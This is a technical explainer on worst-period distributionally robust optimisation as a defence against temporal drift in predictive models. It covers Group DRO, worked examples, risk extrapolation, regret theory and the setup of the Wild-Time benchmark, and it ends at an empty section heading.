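# Distributionally robust optimisation over time periods as a defence against temporal drift

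## Temporal drift and training for the worst past period

Distributionally robust optimisation over time periods is a way of training a predictive model on dated records. The model learns from past cases, each pairing inputs (such as a patient's test results) with an outcome (such as whether the patient returned to hospital within a month), to predict outcomes in later cases. Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest average error over all past cases. The robust version divides those cases into periods, such as calendar years, and looks for the model with the lowest error in its worst period. The hope is that a model that does tolerably in every past period will also do tolerably in a future that differs from most of them.

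### Kinds of drift

Temporal drift is a change over time in the distribution that produces the data, which makes later data differ from the training data. For example, many offices closed in 2020, so commuter traffic no longer matched the 2019 records used to train a forecasting model. Researchers write the distribution of inputs x and outcomes y as P(x, y). Drift can change P(x), which describes how often each kind of input occurs, or P(y | x), which describes how the outcome depends on the input, or both.

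Covariate shift is a change in the inputs alone. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car detector trained only on pictures taken on sunny days. Rain and snow are new to it, but what counts as a car has not changed. Concept drift is a change in P(y | x). In the same paper's example, a patient who takes a drug for a long time may grow resistant to it, so the same dose has a weaker effect.

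Barboza and colleagues, like much of the literature on data streams, use "concept drift" for any change in P(x, y), whereas Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, use it only for changes in P(y | x). The narrow sense is more useful for judging a defence. Under pure covariate shift, one sufficiently flexible model can be right in every period. For example, a detector can learn to recognise cars in both sunshine and snow. Under concept drift in the narrow sense, the relationship between inputs and labels changes, so a single model that ignores the date has to be wrong in some periods. Training methods differ in how they distribute that error across periods.

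How much accuracy models lose to drift depends heavily on the task. Holzinger and Colletti trained models on all data up to a cutoff and tested them on later periods. One task was to tell the sex of American high-school seniors from yearbook portraits taken between 1905 and 2013. Convolutional networks, a standard type of image model, scored near 93% on held-out portraits from the last period of their training data and about 79% on later years. A small, plainer network lost only 7.1 points, but its initial accuracy was much lower. On a second task, sorting scientific abstracts by subject, the models trained for the task lost just 2.7 to 3.4 points on a measure of ranking quality. A defence that lowers accuracy by two or three points looks worthwhile for the convolutional networks on the yearbook task but hard to justify for the models that sort abstracts.

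Drift also varies in how it unfolds over time. *CaDrift* (2026) distinguishes abrupt drift, which happens in a single step, from gradual drift, in which the old and new distributions coexist for a while, and incremental drift, in which the distribution changes slightly at every step. Drift can also be recurrent, meaning that an old pattern returns. *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (2026) gives the example of public transport, whose use differs between weekdays and weekends. A method that prepares for each past period separately is best suited to recurrent drift.

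### From the average to the worst period

A period is a stretch of time whose data one treats as a single distribution, perhaps a year, a three-year block or a sliding window. The target period is the later one in which people will use the model. Suppose that the past contains T periods, and write $L_t(\theta)$ for the expected loss in period t of a model with parameters $\theta$, where the loss is a number that grows with the error of a prediction. Average-loss training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation or ERM, solves

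$$\min_\theta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{n_t}{n} L_t(\theta),$$

where $n_t$ of the n records come from period t. (In practice the average over the records stands in for the expected loss.) Each period counts in proportion to its records, so one odd year in twenty has little influence on the result. Worst-period training replaces the weighted sum by a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \max_{t=1,\dots,T} L_t(\theta).$$

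This is group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) with time periods as the groups. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues developed it for large neural networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), using groups such as photographs of waterbirds against a land background. The objective does not depend on what defines a group, which is why others could apply it to time periods. According to *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026), which adapts the method to training language models to reason, Group DRO has become a standard tool for raising accuracy on the worst group.

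Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) means choosing the model whose loss is lowest under the worst distribution in a stated set, called the ambiguity set or, in many machine-learning papers, the uncertainty set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should buy if he knows the mean and variance of demand but not its full distribution. Part of DRO's appeal is that it is less conservative than plain robust optimisation, which prepares for the worst value an unknown quantity could take, whatever the probabilities within the range.

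The ambiguity set for dated data can be chosen in several ways. The simplest set is the list of past periods. It can be extended to include every mixture of them, such as 70 per cent 2015 data and 30 per cent 2020 data, but Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, show that this leaves the objective unchanged. Another choice is a ball, which contains all distributions within some distance of the recorded data. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DRO*, provide software for many versions of it, and say that a lack of such tools still limits the practical use of DRO. The distance is often the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another. Keehan, Anderson and Wiesemann (2025), in *Don't Look Back in Anger*, centre their ball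 on a version of the recorded data that gives older records less weight.

The two constructions can be combined. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) puts a neighbourhood around each group because the data from a single hospital or region may themselves drift. If some records from the target period are already available, they can be added to the set directly or help rule out distributions that do not fit them.

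The choice of set matters because a model trained against a larger set gives up more performance under likely conditions to prepare for unlikely ones, a sacrifice usually called conservatism. For Wasserstein balls, *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) derives bounds on the loss in the target environment, which show that a larger radius makes the model less sensitive to a shift but also introduces a loss of its own. Sagawa and colleagues preferred groups to a broad ball for this reason, warning that the ball can produce "overly pessimistic" models tuned to implausible distributions.

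Worst-period training has no radius to adjust, so the size of the ambiguity set depends on how the past is divided into periods. Using a single period for the whole record is equivalent to average-loss training. Finer periods make the set larger, since each year is a mixture of its months. As Kuhn and colleagues explain, users can shrink a ball-shaped ambiguity set towards a point as records accumulate, whereas a set made of past periods stays as wide as the differences between those periods, however many records each one holds.

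### Four periods and one number

A small example shows the method's benefits and drawbacks. Suppose a model must predict a single number under squared loss, using data from four past periods with equal amounts of data and equal noise. The number's mean was 0 in the first three periods and 1 in the fourth. If the noise has variance $s^2$, predicting c in a period with mean m has expected loss $s^2 + (c-m)^2$. Predicting m gives the lowest possible expected loss, $s^2$. Regret, or excess loss, is the model's loss minus the lowest loss attainable in the same conditions, so here it is $(c-m)^2$.

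Average-loss training predicts the overall mean, 0.25. Worst-period training predicts 0.5, where the excess losses on a period with mean 0 and a period with mean 1 are equal. Moving the prediction toward either mean increases the excess loss on a period with the other mean. A forecaster who uses only the latest period predicts 1. The excess loss of each prediction in the next period depends on that period's mean.

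| Mean in the next period | Average-loss training (predicts 0.25) | Worst-period training (predicts 0.5) | Latest period alone (predicts 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5625 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.0625 | 2.25 | 1 |

The first two rows show the intended protection. Worst-period training has an excess loss of 0.25 whether the next period resembles the common past or the rare one, while each of the other two predictions does badly in one of these cases. But worst-period training is also conservative. If the mean returns to 0, as in three of the four past periods, its excess loss is four times that of average-loss training, as the first row shows.

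In the third row, which represents a trend, the future mean of 2 lies outside everything on record, so a guarantee over past periods doesn't cover it. Worst-period training still does better than the average because it gives more weight to the odd period, which happens to lie in the direction of the trend. Training on recent data does better than either. The worst-period objective ignores the order of the periods. If the sequence had been 1, 0, 0, 0, it would still have given 0.5, although the natural interpretation would be that an old disturbance had passed. Training on the latest period alone would then give 0, which would be exactly right if nothing further changed.

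Giving recent data more weight is therefore the obvious alternative whenever drift has a direction. A common method is exponential weighting, in which each step back in time reduces a record's influence by a constant factor. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) proposes a model of random shifts that may explain why such weighting works well on real data. But Keehan and colleagues describe a dilemma in choosing how much history to use. A long history makes estimates more precise but may tie them to outdated conditions, while a short one avoids that bias but leaves more noise. The four-period example avoids this problem because it gives the exact mean of each period. If the last period had a dozen noisy records instead, "predict 1" would itself be an unreliable estimate.

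### The algorithm

One can find the worst-period answer by hand for a single number. For a network with millions of parameters, Sagawa and colleagues use an iterative procedure that keeps a weight for every group. When the groups are periods, the weights start equal and each round goes as follows.

1. Compute the model's current loss in each period.
2. Multiply each period's weight by exp(step size × loss), so that periods with a high loss gain weight.
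3. Divide every weight by the sum of the weights, so that they again add up to 1.
4. Change the model's parameters by a small step that reduces the weighted loss (a gradient step).

Their published version saves computation by drawing one group at random each round, taking an example or small batch from it, and updating only that group's weight before the division.

With a noise variance of 0.5 and a model that currently predicts 0, the losses in the four-period example are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The weights start at 0.25 each, and their step size is 1. Multiplying by exp(0.5), about 1.649, raises each of the first three weights to 0.412, and multiplying by exp(1.5), about 4.482, raises the fourth to 1.120. Dividing by the sum of the four weights, 2.357, gives about 0.175 for each of the first three periods and 0.475 for the fourth.

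With a step size of 0.1 for the model, the gradient step then moves the prediction from 0 to 0.095, almost twice as far towards the fourth period as the 0.05 it would reach under equal weights. The fourth period's weight keeps growing as long as its loss is the highest. Once the prediction passes 0.5, the first three periods have the higher loss and their weights grow instead. The process balances at a prediction of 0.5, with a weight of one sixth on each of the first three periods and one half on the fourth.

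Average-loss training would also have given 0.5 if every record of the fourth period had appeared three times in the data set. Sagawa and colleagues prove that for convex losses (bowl-shaped ones, with no false minima), some fixed reweighting of the data always has the worst-case solution among its minimisers. So for simple models, worst-period training amounts to a rule for choosing weights. The equivalence can fail for neural networks, whose losses are not convex. In a two-point counterexample from the same paper, the robust solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting gives a worst-case loss of 1.0.

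The convergence guarantee also assumes convex losses. It bounds the gap between the worst-group loss of the parameters averaged over all rounds and the best possible worst-group loss. The bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, and grows slightly faster than in proportion to the number of groups. Dividing the past into months instead of years therefore makes the bound more than twelve times as large for the same number of rounds, and leaves fewer records from which to estimate each period's loss. Computation is a minor concern, since the measured running time was within 5 per cent of that of ordinary training.

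### Why large networks need regularisation

The method did little when Sagawa and colleagues first ran it on large networks with the usual settings. They used three data sets. Waterbirds consists of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and only 56 of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. CelebA contains celebrity faces labelled by hair colour, and blond men are the rare group. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences labelled by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Its rare group is pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first but contains a negation.

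When trained to convergence, the networks fitted nearly every training example with both average-loss training and Group DRO. On new examples, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 41.1% with both methods, and Group DRO raised it from 65.7% to 66.4% on MultiNLI. The gain on Waterbirds was larger, from 60.0% to 76.9%, but worst-group accuracy was still about 20 points below the average over all birds.

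If the training loss is close to zero in every group, the multiplier in the second step is close to exp(0) = 1, and the group weights barely change. A model with zero training loss already minimises both the average and the worst-group training loss. It generalises poorly to the rare group because it has memorised the few training examples without learning anything that applies to new ones.

The remedy was regularisation, meaning any technique that keeps a model from fitting its training data perfectly. Raising the penalty on large parameter values from its default of 0.0001 to 0.1 for CelebA and 1.0 for Waterbirds brought Group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 86.7% and 84.6%, respectively. Average-loss training did worse under the same penalties than before, at 37.8% and 21.3%, because a model that can no longer fit all its training data loses accuracy on the rare group first. On MultiNLI,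 the heavier penalty did not help, but stopping training early did.

The comparison to rely on is the one in which each method was tuned separately, because it is unfair to compare two methods under conditions that suit only one of them. That comparison also added a correction for group size to Group DRO.

| Data set | Average accuracy, average-loss training | Average accuracy, Group DRO | Worst-group accuracy, average-loss training | Worst-group accuracy, Group DRO |
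|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group by 11 to 41 points and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. On the image datasets, the simpler method of sampling equally often from each group during training achieved much of the same gain, with worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA. On MultiNLI, however, it reached only 64.8%, which was worse than training on the average loss. Group DRO's results are impressive, but every group in the tests also appeared in training, whereas a target period may not match any of the training periods.

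Later work has confirmed that the method fails without regularisation. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) proves that, for linear models with more parameters than examples and for very wide neural networks, any procedure that trains by reweighting examples ends with nearly the same model as average-loss training, even if the examples' weights change during training. *Contextures* (2025) restates the result and names Group DRO as one of the procedures it covers. *STaR-DRO* (2026) applied a related reweighting method to Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, and found that stronger regularisation lowered the losses of the hard groups and narrowed the range of validation losses across groups from about 0.12 to 0.08. When worst-period training of a large network shows no benefit, the drift may have been of a kind the method could not help with, or the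 network may have fitted all its training periods so well that reweighting them had no effect.

### The case for preparing for the worst period

Proponents argue that a low average loss can hide a period in which a model does badly. If a model's loss on twenty years of hospital records is 1 in nineteen of the years and 5 in the year of an epidemic, the average is only 1.2, which gives no sign of the bad year. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) makes the argument for patients grouped by the combination of tests that their doctors ordered. Each group's share of the training data reflects the ordering habits of the time, which may change as clinical practice evolves. Even if the shares stay the same, the average loss can be low while predictions for a small group are poor. The argument also applies to periods, because the proportion of epidemic years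 in the records depends on when record-keeping happened to begin and is a poor guide to how much of the coming year will look like an epidemic.

The four-period example shows when this argument holds. Let p be the chance that the next mean is 1, and suppose that otherwise it is 0. The expected excess loss is then 0.0625 + 0.5p for average-loss training, 0.25 for worst-period training and 1 − p for training on the latest period alone. Worst-period training is the best of the three when p lies between 0.375 and 0.75. But the rare condition, a mean of 1, held in only one of the four past periods, and at p = 0.25 average-loss training has a lower expected excess loss, 0.1875. The argument therefore fails in this example if one accepts the historical frequency and counts only expected squared error.

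One good reason to reject those terms is that p may be unknown. If the world is drifting, past frequencies should be distrusted, and a method whose excess loss is 0.25 in both cases does not depend on getting p right. Kuhn and colleagues connect DRO with long-standing work in economics on ambiguity aversion, the preference for known risks over unknown ones. That work includes a formal theory in which people judge each option by its expected value under the least favourable probabilities they consider possible.

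The other reason is that harm often grows faster than squared error. Suppose the number is a drug requirement, and an error of up to 0.6 does no damage but anything larger is fatal. Setting the noise aside, predicting 0.25 kills the patient when the mean is 1, and predicting 1 kills the patient when the mean is 0. Of the three predictions, only 0.5 is safe in both cases, and a one-in-four chance of the rare condition is reason enough to choose it. Its mild loss in ordinary times does not matter by comparison. The method is most clearly right when errors do serious harm and are hard to undo, and when the coming period may well resemble a bad one that has already occurred.

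Rosenfeld and colleagues object that worst-case analysis is "often unnecessarily conservative", since no adversary chooses future conditions to make the model fail, and a reasonable method should do considerably better when conditions aren't adversarial. They accept worst-case analysis for safety-critical uses. Their objection seems to me decisive for a retailer forecasting next month's sales, who can absorb a poor month and retrain, but much weaker for the hospital.

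## What a guarantee over past periods says about an unseen one

Users need a model to work in a later period than those it was trained on, so the value of worst-period training depends on how that later period relates to the training periods. Rosenfeld and colleagues analyse what follows if the future is a mixture of past periods, and what changes if it is not. Their theory applies to data divided into groups of any kind, including time periods.

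### The worst mixture is a single period

Suppose that there are E past periods and that a fraction $\lambda_e$ of future cases resembles those of period e. The fractions are at least zero and add up to 1. Since expected loss is an average over cases, a model's loss on the mixture is the same weighted average of its losses in the separate periods:

$$L_\lambda(\theta) = \sum_{e=1}^{E} \lambda_e L_e(\theta).$$

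If a model's losses in three past periods are 1, 2 and 4, its loss on an equal mixture of the first and third periods is 2.5. The loss on any mixture is a weighted average of the three losses, so it cannot exceed 4, and it equals 4 when the future consists entirely of the third period. The loss on the worst mixture therefore equals the loss in the worst period. This holds for every model, so the model with the lowest worst-period loss also has the lowest worst-mixture loss.

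Worst-period training guarantees that if the target period mixes cases like those of past periods, in any proportions, the model's expected loss will not exceed its loss in its worst past period. No other model of the same type has a lower bound. The bound may still be high. If a model's worst past period was an epidemic year in which it misclassified 30 per cent of patients, the guarantee is only that its expected error rate will not exceed 30 per cent. The guarantee also does not cover a new disease, or a change in how an old one responds to treatment, if no past period contains anything like it.

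The proof also requires the loss to be an average over cases. *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (2026) points out that a ratio of two averages is not linear in the mixture, so the proof does not directly apply to it. The equivalence can fail for measures of ranking. Suppose that a model scores every sick patient 0.4 and every healthy one 0.2 in one period, and 0.9 and 0.6 in another. It ranks patients perfectly within each period. In an equal mixture of the two, the sick patients at 0.4 rank below the healthy ones at 0.6, and the model orders only three quarters of the sick–healthy pairs correctly. A hospital that judges its models by ranking quality therefore can't assume that a model will do at least as well in a new year as it did in the worst past year, even if the new year is a mixture of past ones.

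### Futures near the edge of the record

A new period's mean can lie between the means of two past periods without the new period being a mixture of them. Suppose that a quantity averaged 0 in one period and 1 in another, with the same small noise in both. A half-and-half mixture then contains two clusters of cases, one around 0 and one around 1. A new period in which every case falls near 0.5 is not a mixture of the two.

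*Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (Freni, Fries and colleagues, 2025) shows that the guarantee can still cover such a period if its regression function, which gives the average outcome for each input, is a weighted average of the past ones and the distribution of inputs stays the same. For squared error, the noise variance must stay the same too. The result holds because the squared gap between a prediction and an average of several values is never larger than the average of the squared gaps to each value, and so never larger than the largest of them. The paper also proves that the mixture equivalence still holds if each period's loss is replaced by its regret. The extension to unseen periods is useful for concept drift that stays within its historical range, but it excludes covariate shift, and few dated data sets have an input distribution that never changes.

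One can also treat the periods as a sample. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) assumes that the training domains are independent draws from a population of domains, and bounds how many a learner needs to be accurate on new draws if it minimises the largest error across the training domains. Calendar years rarely fit that assumption. If demand for a product rises every year, next year's demand will probably be higher than any on record, however many years the record covers.

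Causal knowledge can also extend a guarantee beyond mixtures of past periods. In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025), the adversary searches for the worst target domain consistent with the training data and a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. Someone has to supply the graph, and it has to remain correct after the drift.

### Letting the weights go negative

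In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020) proposed risk extrapolation to try to prepare for shifts larger than any on record without using a causal graph. The method keeps the formula for a mixture but lets each weight fall slightly below zero, to a minimum of $-\alpha$, as long as the weights still add up to 1. The negative weights are meant to move the mixture past the worst period, away from the others.

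To find the worst case, first give every period the minimum weight. This contributes $-\alpha$ times the sum of all E losses, and leaves a weight of $1 + E\alpha$ to hand out. The adversary does most harm by putting all of it on the worst period, so the objective becomes

$$\min_\theta \left[(1+E\alpha)\max_e L_e(\theta) - \alpha \sum_{e=1}^{E} L_e(\theta)\right].$$

With $\alpha = 0$ this is worst-period training. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and three periods, it gives the following results for two models.

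| Model | Losses in the three periods | Average loss | Worst-period loss | Extrapolated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 4 | 2.33 | 4 | 1.3 × 4 − 0.1 × 7 = 4.5 |
| B | 4.2, 4.2, 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 1.3 × 4.2 − 0.1 × 12.6 = 4.2 |

Average-loss training and worst-period training both select model A. Risk extrapolation selects model B for any $\alpha$ above 0.04, although B is worse in every past period. That choice makes sense only if model A's losses are uneven because it relies on something that changes between periods. If the change continues, model A's loss may rise well above 4, while model B's may stay the same.

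Krueger and colleagues tested this on Colored MNIST, where the task is to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9 and colour is a misleading clue. Green digits belonged to the higher class 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test set. Average-loss training reached 17.1% accuracy on the test set and Group DRO 22.3%, both far worse than guessing. Risk extrapolation reached 66.1%, and a simpler variant that penalises the variance of the losses across groups reached 68.7%. Their accuracy on the training data was lower, at 72.4% and 71.5% respectively, compared with 87.4% for average-loss training.

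These gains are real, but they overstate how well the method would do on an unseen period. The paper notes that some of the results came from tuning on the test set, which is impossible when the test set is the future. When Krueger and colleagues chose the variance method's settings using only the training domains, it scored within a point of average-loss training on all four data sets they used from the DomainBed benchmark suite. The Colored MNIST shift is also far larger than "slightly negative" weights could produce, because reaching a 10% association from 80% and 90% takes weights of 8 and −7. The method succeeded there because it pushed the network to ignore colour.

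Negative weights can also produce negative probabilities, which describe a future that could not occur. They also extrapolate losses without using the order of the periods. In the four-period example, the worst-period prediction of 0.5 has the same excess loss in every period, so any weights that add up to 1 give the same loss. Risk extrapolation therefore leaves the prediction unchanged, even if the mean is about to move to 2. When some periods are noisier than others, the easiest way to equalise the losses may be to predict badly in the less noisy ones.

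Equal losses justify confidence about new conditions in one setting. For linear models, Krueger and colleagues prove that a model with equal losses under three distinct interventions on each input recovers the true causal coefficients, provided that the inputs include every cause of the outcome and the causal mechanism never changes. With ten inputs, that would take thirty periods, each supplying a different one of these interventions.

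### A game of many rounds

In a single-round game between a learner and an adversary, the adversary's best move is always to pick one period, even if negative weights are allowed. Rosenfeld and colleagues thought this hid what makes extrapolation hard, so they proposed a repeated game in which both players know the E distributions. Each round goes as follows.

1. The learner chooses a model.
2. The adversary chooses weights on the E distributions.
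3. The learner suffers the model's expected loss under those weights, and may revise the model before the next round.

If $f_t$ is the loss function in round t and $\theta_t$ the model chosen for it, the score after T rounds is

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(\theta_t) - \min_\theta \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(\theta).$$

This is regret against the best fixed model, the one that would have done best if the learner had used it in every round. It is a weaker standard than regret against the best model for each round. A learner does well if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, because its average regret per round then shrinks towards zero.

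The main theorem assumes strongly convex losses, which curve upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount. Squared error in a linear regression usually qualifies, but the loss of a deep network does not. If the adversary may use only true mixtures, it can force any learner's regret to grow at least in proportion to log T. This bound depends on how much the periods disagree, and vanishes if one model is best in all of them. Retraining after each round on the average loss over all rounds so far keeps regret to the same order. Average-loss training is therefore minimax-optimal, meaning that no method has a better growth rate against the worst possible sequence.

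Negative weights make the game much harder. Subtracting one convex loss from another can leave a function that has several local minima or is unbounded below, and Rosenfeld and colleagues use this to prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $T$. However, the adversary in their proof wins by using a future that cannot happen. With $\alpha = 1$, the proof combines the losses $\theta^2$ and $\theta^4 + \theta^2/2$ into $1.5\theta^2 - \theta^4$, which is −10 at $\theta = 2$. They show that both original losses can arise from squared error, but no real distribution has a negative expected squared error.

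Their other results assume a weaker adversary, who must fix the entire sequence before play begins. Slow-growing regret is then possible, but achieving it is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it unless P = NP. For true mixtures, the learner only has to minimise a convex function. The two cases differ less in regret than in computation. The weaker adversary can still force any learner to a regret of order √T, and average-loss training with random noise added to its objective attains that rate, given a solver for the hard optimisation problem. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, √T is 100, while the log T rate for mixtures gives about 9.

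These theorems partly support average-loss training. But Rosenfeld and colleagues caution that average-loss training often fails under real shifts, so a theory in which nothing can beat it may leave out what matters about those shifts. They suspect that reweighting known groups is the wrong model of a move to new conditions.

### Many rounds and one deployment

Rosenfeld and colleagues argue for scoring by regret on the grounds that conditions are seldom hostile. If the same test distribution keeps appearing, they say, a learner should conclude that it will probably appear again and adapt to it. Under the single-round theory, the learner would keep the same cautious model forever. They criticise experiments that test on one deliberately difficult split of the data on similar grounds. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz averaged results over several splits, no method beat average-loss training.

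A small calculation shows the strength and limit of this argument. Suppose the adversary mixes two distributions with means 0 and 1, and the learner predicts a single number under squared error. The table gives total excess loss over 100 rounds, measured against the best prediction for each round. Every learner starts at 0.5 and sees the exact mean after each round.

| Method | Mean is 0 in every round | Mean rises from 0.01 to 1 in equal steps |
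|---|---|---|
| Best fixed prediction in hindsight | 0 | 8.33 |
| Worst-period training (always 0.5) | 25 | 8.34 |
| Average of all rounds so far | 0.25 | 8.70 |
| Previous round's mean | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When conditions are steady, worst-period training incurs extra loss from its caution in every round, while average-loss training incurs extra loss only once. In the second sequence, average-loss training again has a low regret of 0.37 against the best fixed prediction. But the best fixed prediction is itself poor, and a learner who copies the previous round avoids almost all of the loss. Low regret against a fixed model can hide a large, avoidable loss, so the framework seems especially unhelpful for judging a defence against gradual drift, although Rosenfeld and colleagues offer gradual shift as a setting where it is especially helpful. The theorem favours averaging over copying because it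 concerns the worst sequence, and an adversary who alternated between means of 0 and 1 would give the copier an excess loss of 1 in nearly every round.

The theorems also don't settle what to do when there is only one round. Average regret can be low over a thousand rounds even if one of them is a disaster, and a hospital that installs a model for a year may not get to learn from the disaster and try again. If the hospital's aim is the lowest loss under the worst mixture in that year, worst-period training is optimal by definition, however it performs over many rounds. Rosenfeld and colleagues accept worst-case analysis for safety-critical uses and offer their game as a supplement to it.

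### Guarding against reweighted cases

A user without reliable period labels can pool the records and guard against every moderate reweighting of individual cases. The usual limit on the reweighting is an f-divergence, a measure that is zero when all cases keep their original weight and grows as the weights spread out. This approach covers a larger set of futures, but for classification it may not protect any better.

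Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove this for the 0–1 loss, which counts an error as 1 and a correct answer as 0. Suppose the average squared change in relative weight may be at most 0.5. The adversary's best move is to raise the weight of all misclassified cases equally. A classifier with error rate p then has a worst-case error rate of

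$$p + \sqrt{0.5\,p(1-p)},$$

up to a maximum of 1. This gives 31% for a classifier that is ordinarily wrong 10% of the time, and 48% for one that is wrong 20% of the time. Since the result depends only on p, the classifier with the fewest ordinary errors also has the lowest worst-case error. Robust training and average-loss training have the same solution, except where the worst-case error has already reached 1.

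In practice, training uses a smooth substitute for the 0–1 loss. Hu and colleagues show that for many common substitutes, robust training of a model flexible enough to represent any classifier still produces the best classifier for the training distribution. With less flexible models, robust training amounts to average-loss training with a steeper loss, which makes it more sensitive to outliers. In regression, by contrast, the same loss can serve in training and in use, so the method may protect against the shifts it was designed for.

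They blame the adversary's freedom to weight each case separately, and suggest making groups of cases share a weight. Their proposed groupings include time and place of collection, and grouping by time brings the method back to periods. The worst-case error then depends on how a classifier's mistakes are spread over the years as well as on their overall rate.

Their experiments grouped cases by class or subclass, and tested on the worst reweighting of the same groups. Results varied widely. On the adult data set, ordinary error rose from 15.3% to 18.7% while worst-case error fell from 30.4% to 19.1%, a trade-off many users would accept. On letter, with subclasses as groups, ordinary error nearly doubled, from 17.5% to 34.2%, while worst-case error fell from 52.1% to 43.0%. On satimage, with classes as groups, ordinary error rose by 7 points and worst-case error did not fall. The version without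 groups had a higher ordinary error than average-loss training in all twelve comparisons.

Robustness to reweighted cases can also require more data. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study a family of divergences with a parameter k greater than 1. Lower values permit more extreme weights. With n records, the gap between the trained model's worst-case loss and the best attainable shrinks roughly as

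$$n^{-1/\max(k_*,\,2)}, \qquad k_* = \frac{k}{k-1},$$

and they prove that no method can do better in general, apart from logarithmic factors. At k = 2 or above, halving the gap takes about four times as many records, as in ordinary statistics. At k = 1.5 it takes eight times as many, and at k = 1.25 thirty-two times. The worst-case loss depends on rare cases with high losses, and a sample contains few of them. This is a bound for the hardest problems, and under suitable smoothness conditions the ordinary rate returns once the sample is large enough.

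In a simulation with 100 training records, Duchi and Namkoong gradually rotated the true boundary between two classes away from its position in training. Average-loss training had the lowest mean loss when the boundary had not moved, and the most robust setting, k = 1.5, had the lowest when it had moved far. These results do not conflict with the result for the 0–1 loss, because training and testing both used the hinge loss, which depends on how far a case lies from the model's boundary as well as on which side it falls.

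*The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss, 2026) connects the two lines of work. For the 0–1 loss, average-loss training attains nearly the best possible robust rate, so a special algorithm adds little. But the user still needs more data to guarantee a low worst-case error. By the formula above, a worst-case error of 1% requires an ordinary error of about 0.02%. If a perfect classifier exists and k = 2, the number of records needed for a worst-case error of $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead of the usual $1/\varepsilon$. The need for extra data disappears as the permitted reweighting shrinks to zero, which earlier bounds did not show.

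For some other divergences, no fixed number of records is enough. Li (2026), in *Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with φ-divergences*, proves this for divergences that penalise extreme weights too weakly, including total variation and Hellinger distance. Under these divergences, the adversary can give a sizeable share of the future to a kind of case that was almost absent from the past. If such a case has a probability of one in a thousand, there is about a 60% chance that 500 records will contain none, and the estimated worst case will then miss it.

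Reweighting cannot introduce a kind of case that had no chance of occurring in the past, and neither can mixing periods. A Wasserstein ball can include such cases because it allows probability to move to new values, but Duchi and Namkoong warn that this makes the optimisation harder and limits which problems can be solved.

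## The Wild-Time benchmark: worst-period training on six tasks

In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) ran what is probably still the broadest direct test of worst-period training on real dated records. They trained 13 methods on the earlier part of each of five datasets and scored them on the later part. Their networks, such as DistilBERT (a compressed language model from 2019), are small by 2026 standards, so the results show how worst-period training performed with the models of that time. The comparisons below use accuracy or ranking quality, not regret.

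### Five datasets, six tasks

Yao and colleagues looked for datasets with natural, gradual drift on which models performed substantially worse after the training years. They used one dataset, of hospital records, for two tasks.

| Task | Input | Prediction | Training years | Test years | Training records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | Portrait of a US high-school student | Sex | 1930–1970 | 1971–2013 | 14,901 |
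| Satellite land use | Satellite image | One of 62 land uses | 2002–2012 | 2013–2017 | 76,863 |
| Readmission | Diagnosis and treatment codes | Return to hospital within 15 days | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 116,565 |
| Mortality | Diagnosis and treatment codes | Death in hospital | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 116,565 |
| HuffPost | News headline | One of 11 news categories | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 | 35,558 |
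| arXiv | Title of a research paper | One of 172 subject categories | 2007–2016 | 2017–2022 | 1,017,448 |

The hospital data give each admission only a three-year date range, to protect patients' privacy. That leaves two training periods and two test periods. The table's years for the satellite data follow the paper's image counts, although its main text puts the split three years later.

Each method gets an average score, which is the unweighted mean over the test periods, and a worst-period score, which is the lowest in any one period. Five tasks use accuracy. The mortality task uses AUC because most patients survive their stay, so a model could reach high accuracy by predicting survival for everyone. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor, and guessing gives 50%. Since AUC measures ranking, the guarantee for mixtures of past periods does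 not apply to it.

### Sliding windows as groups

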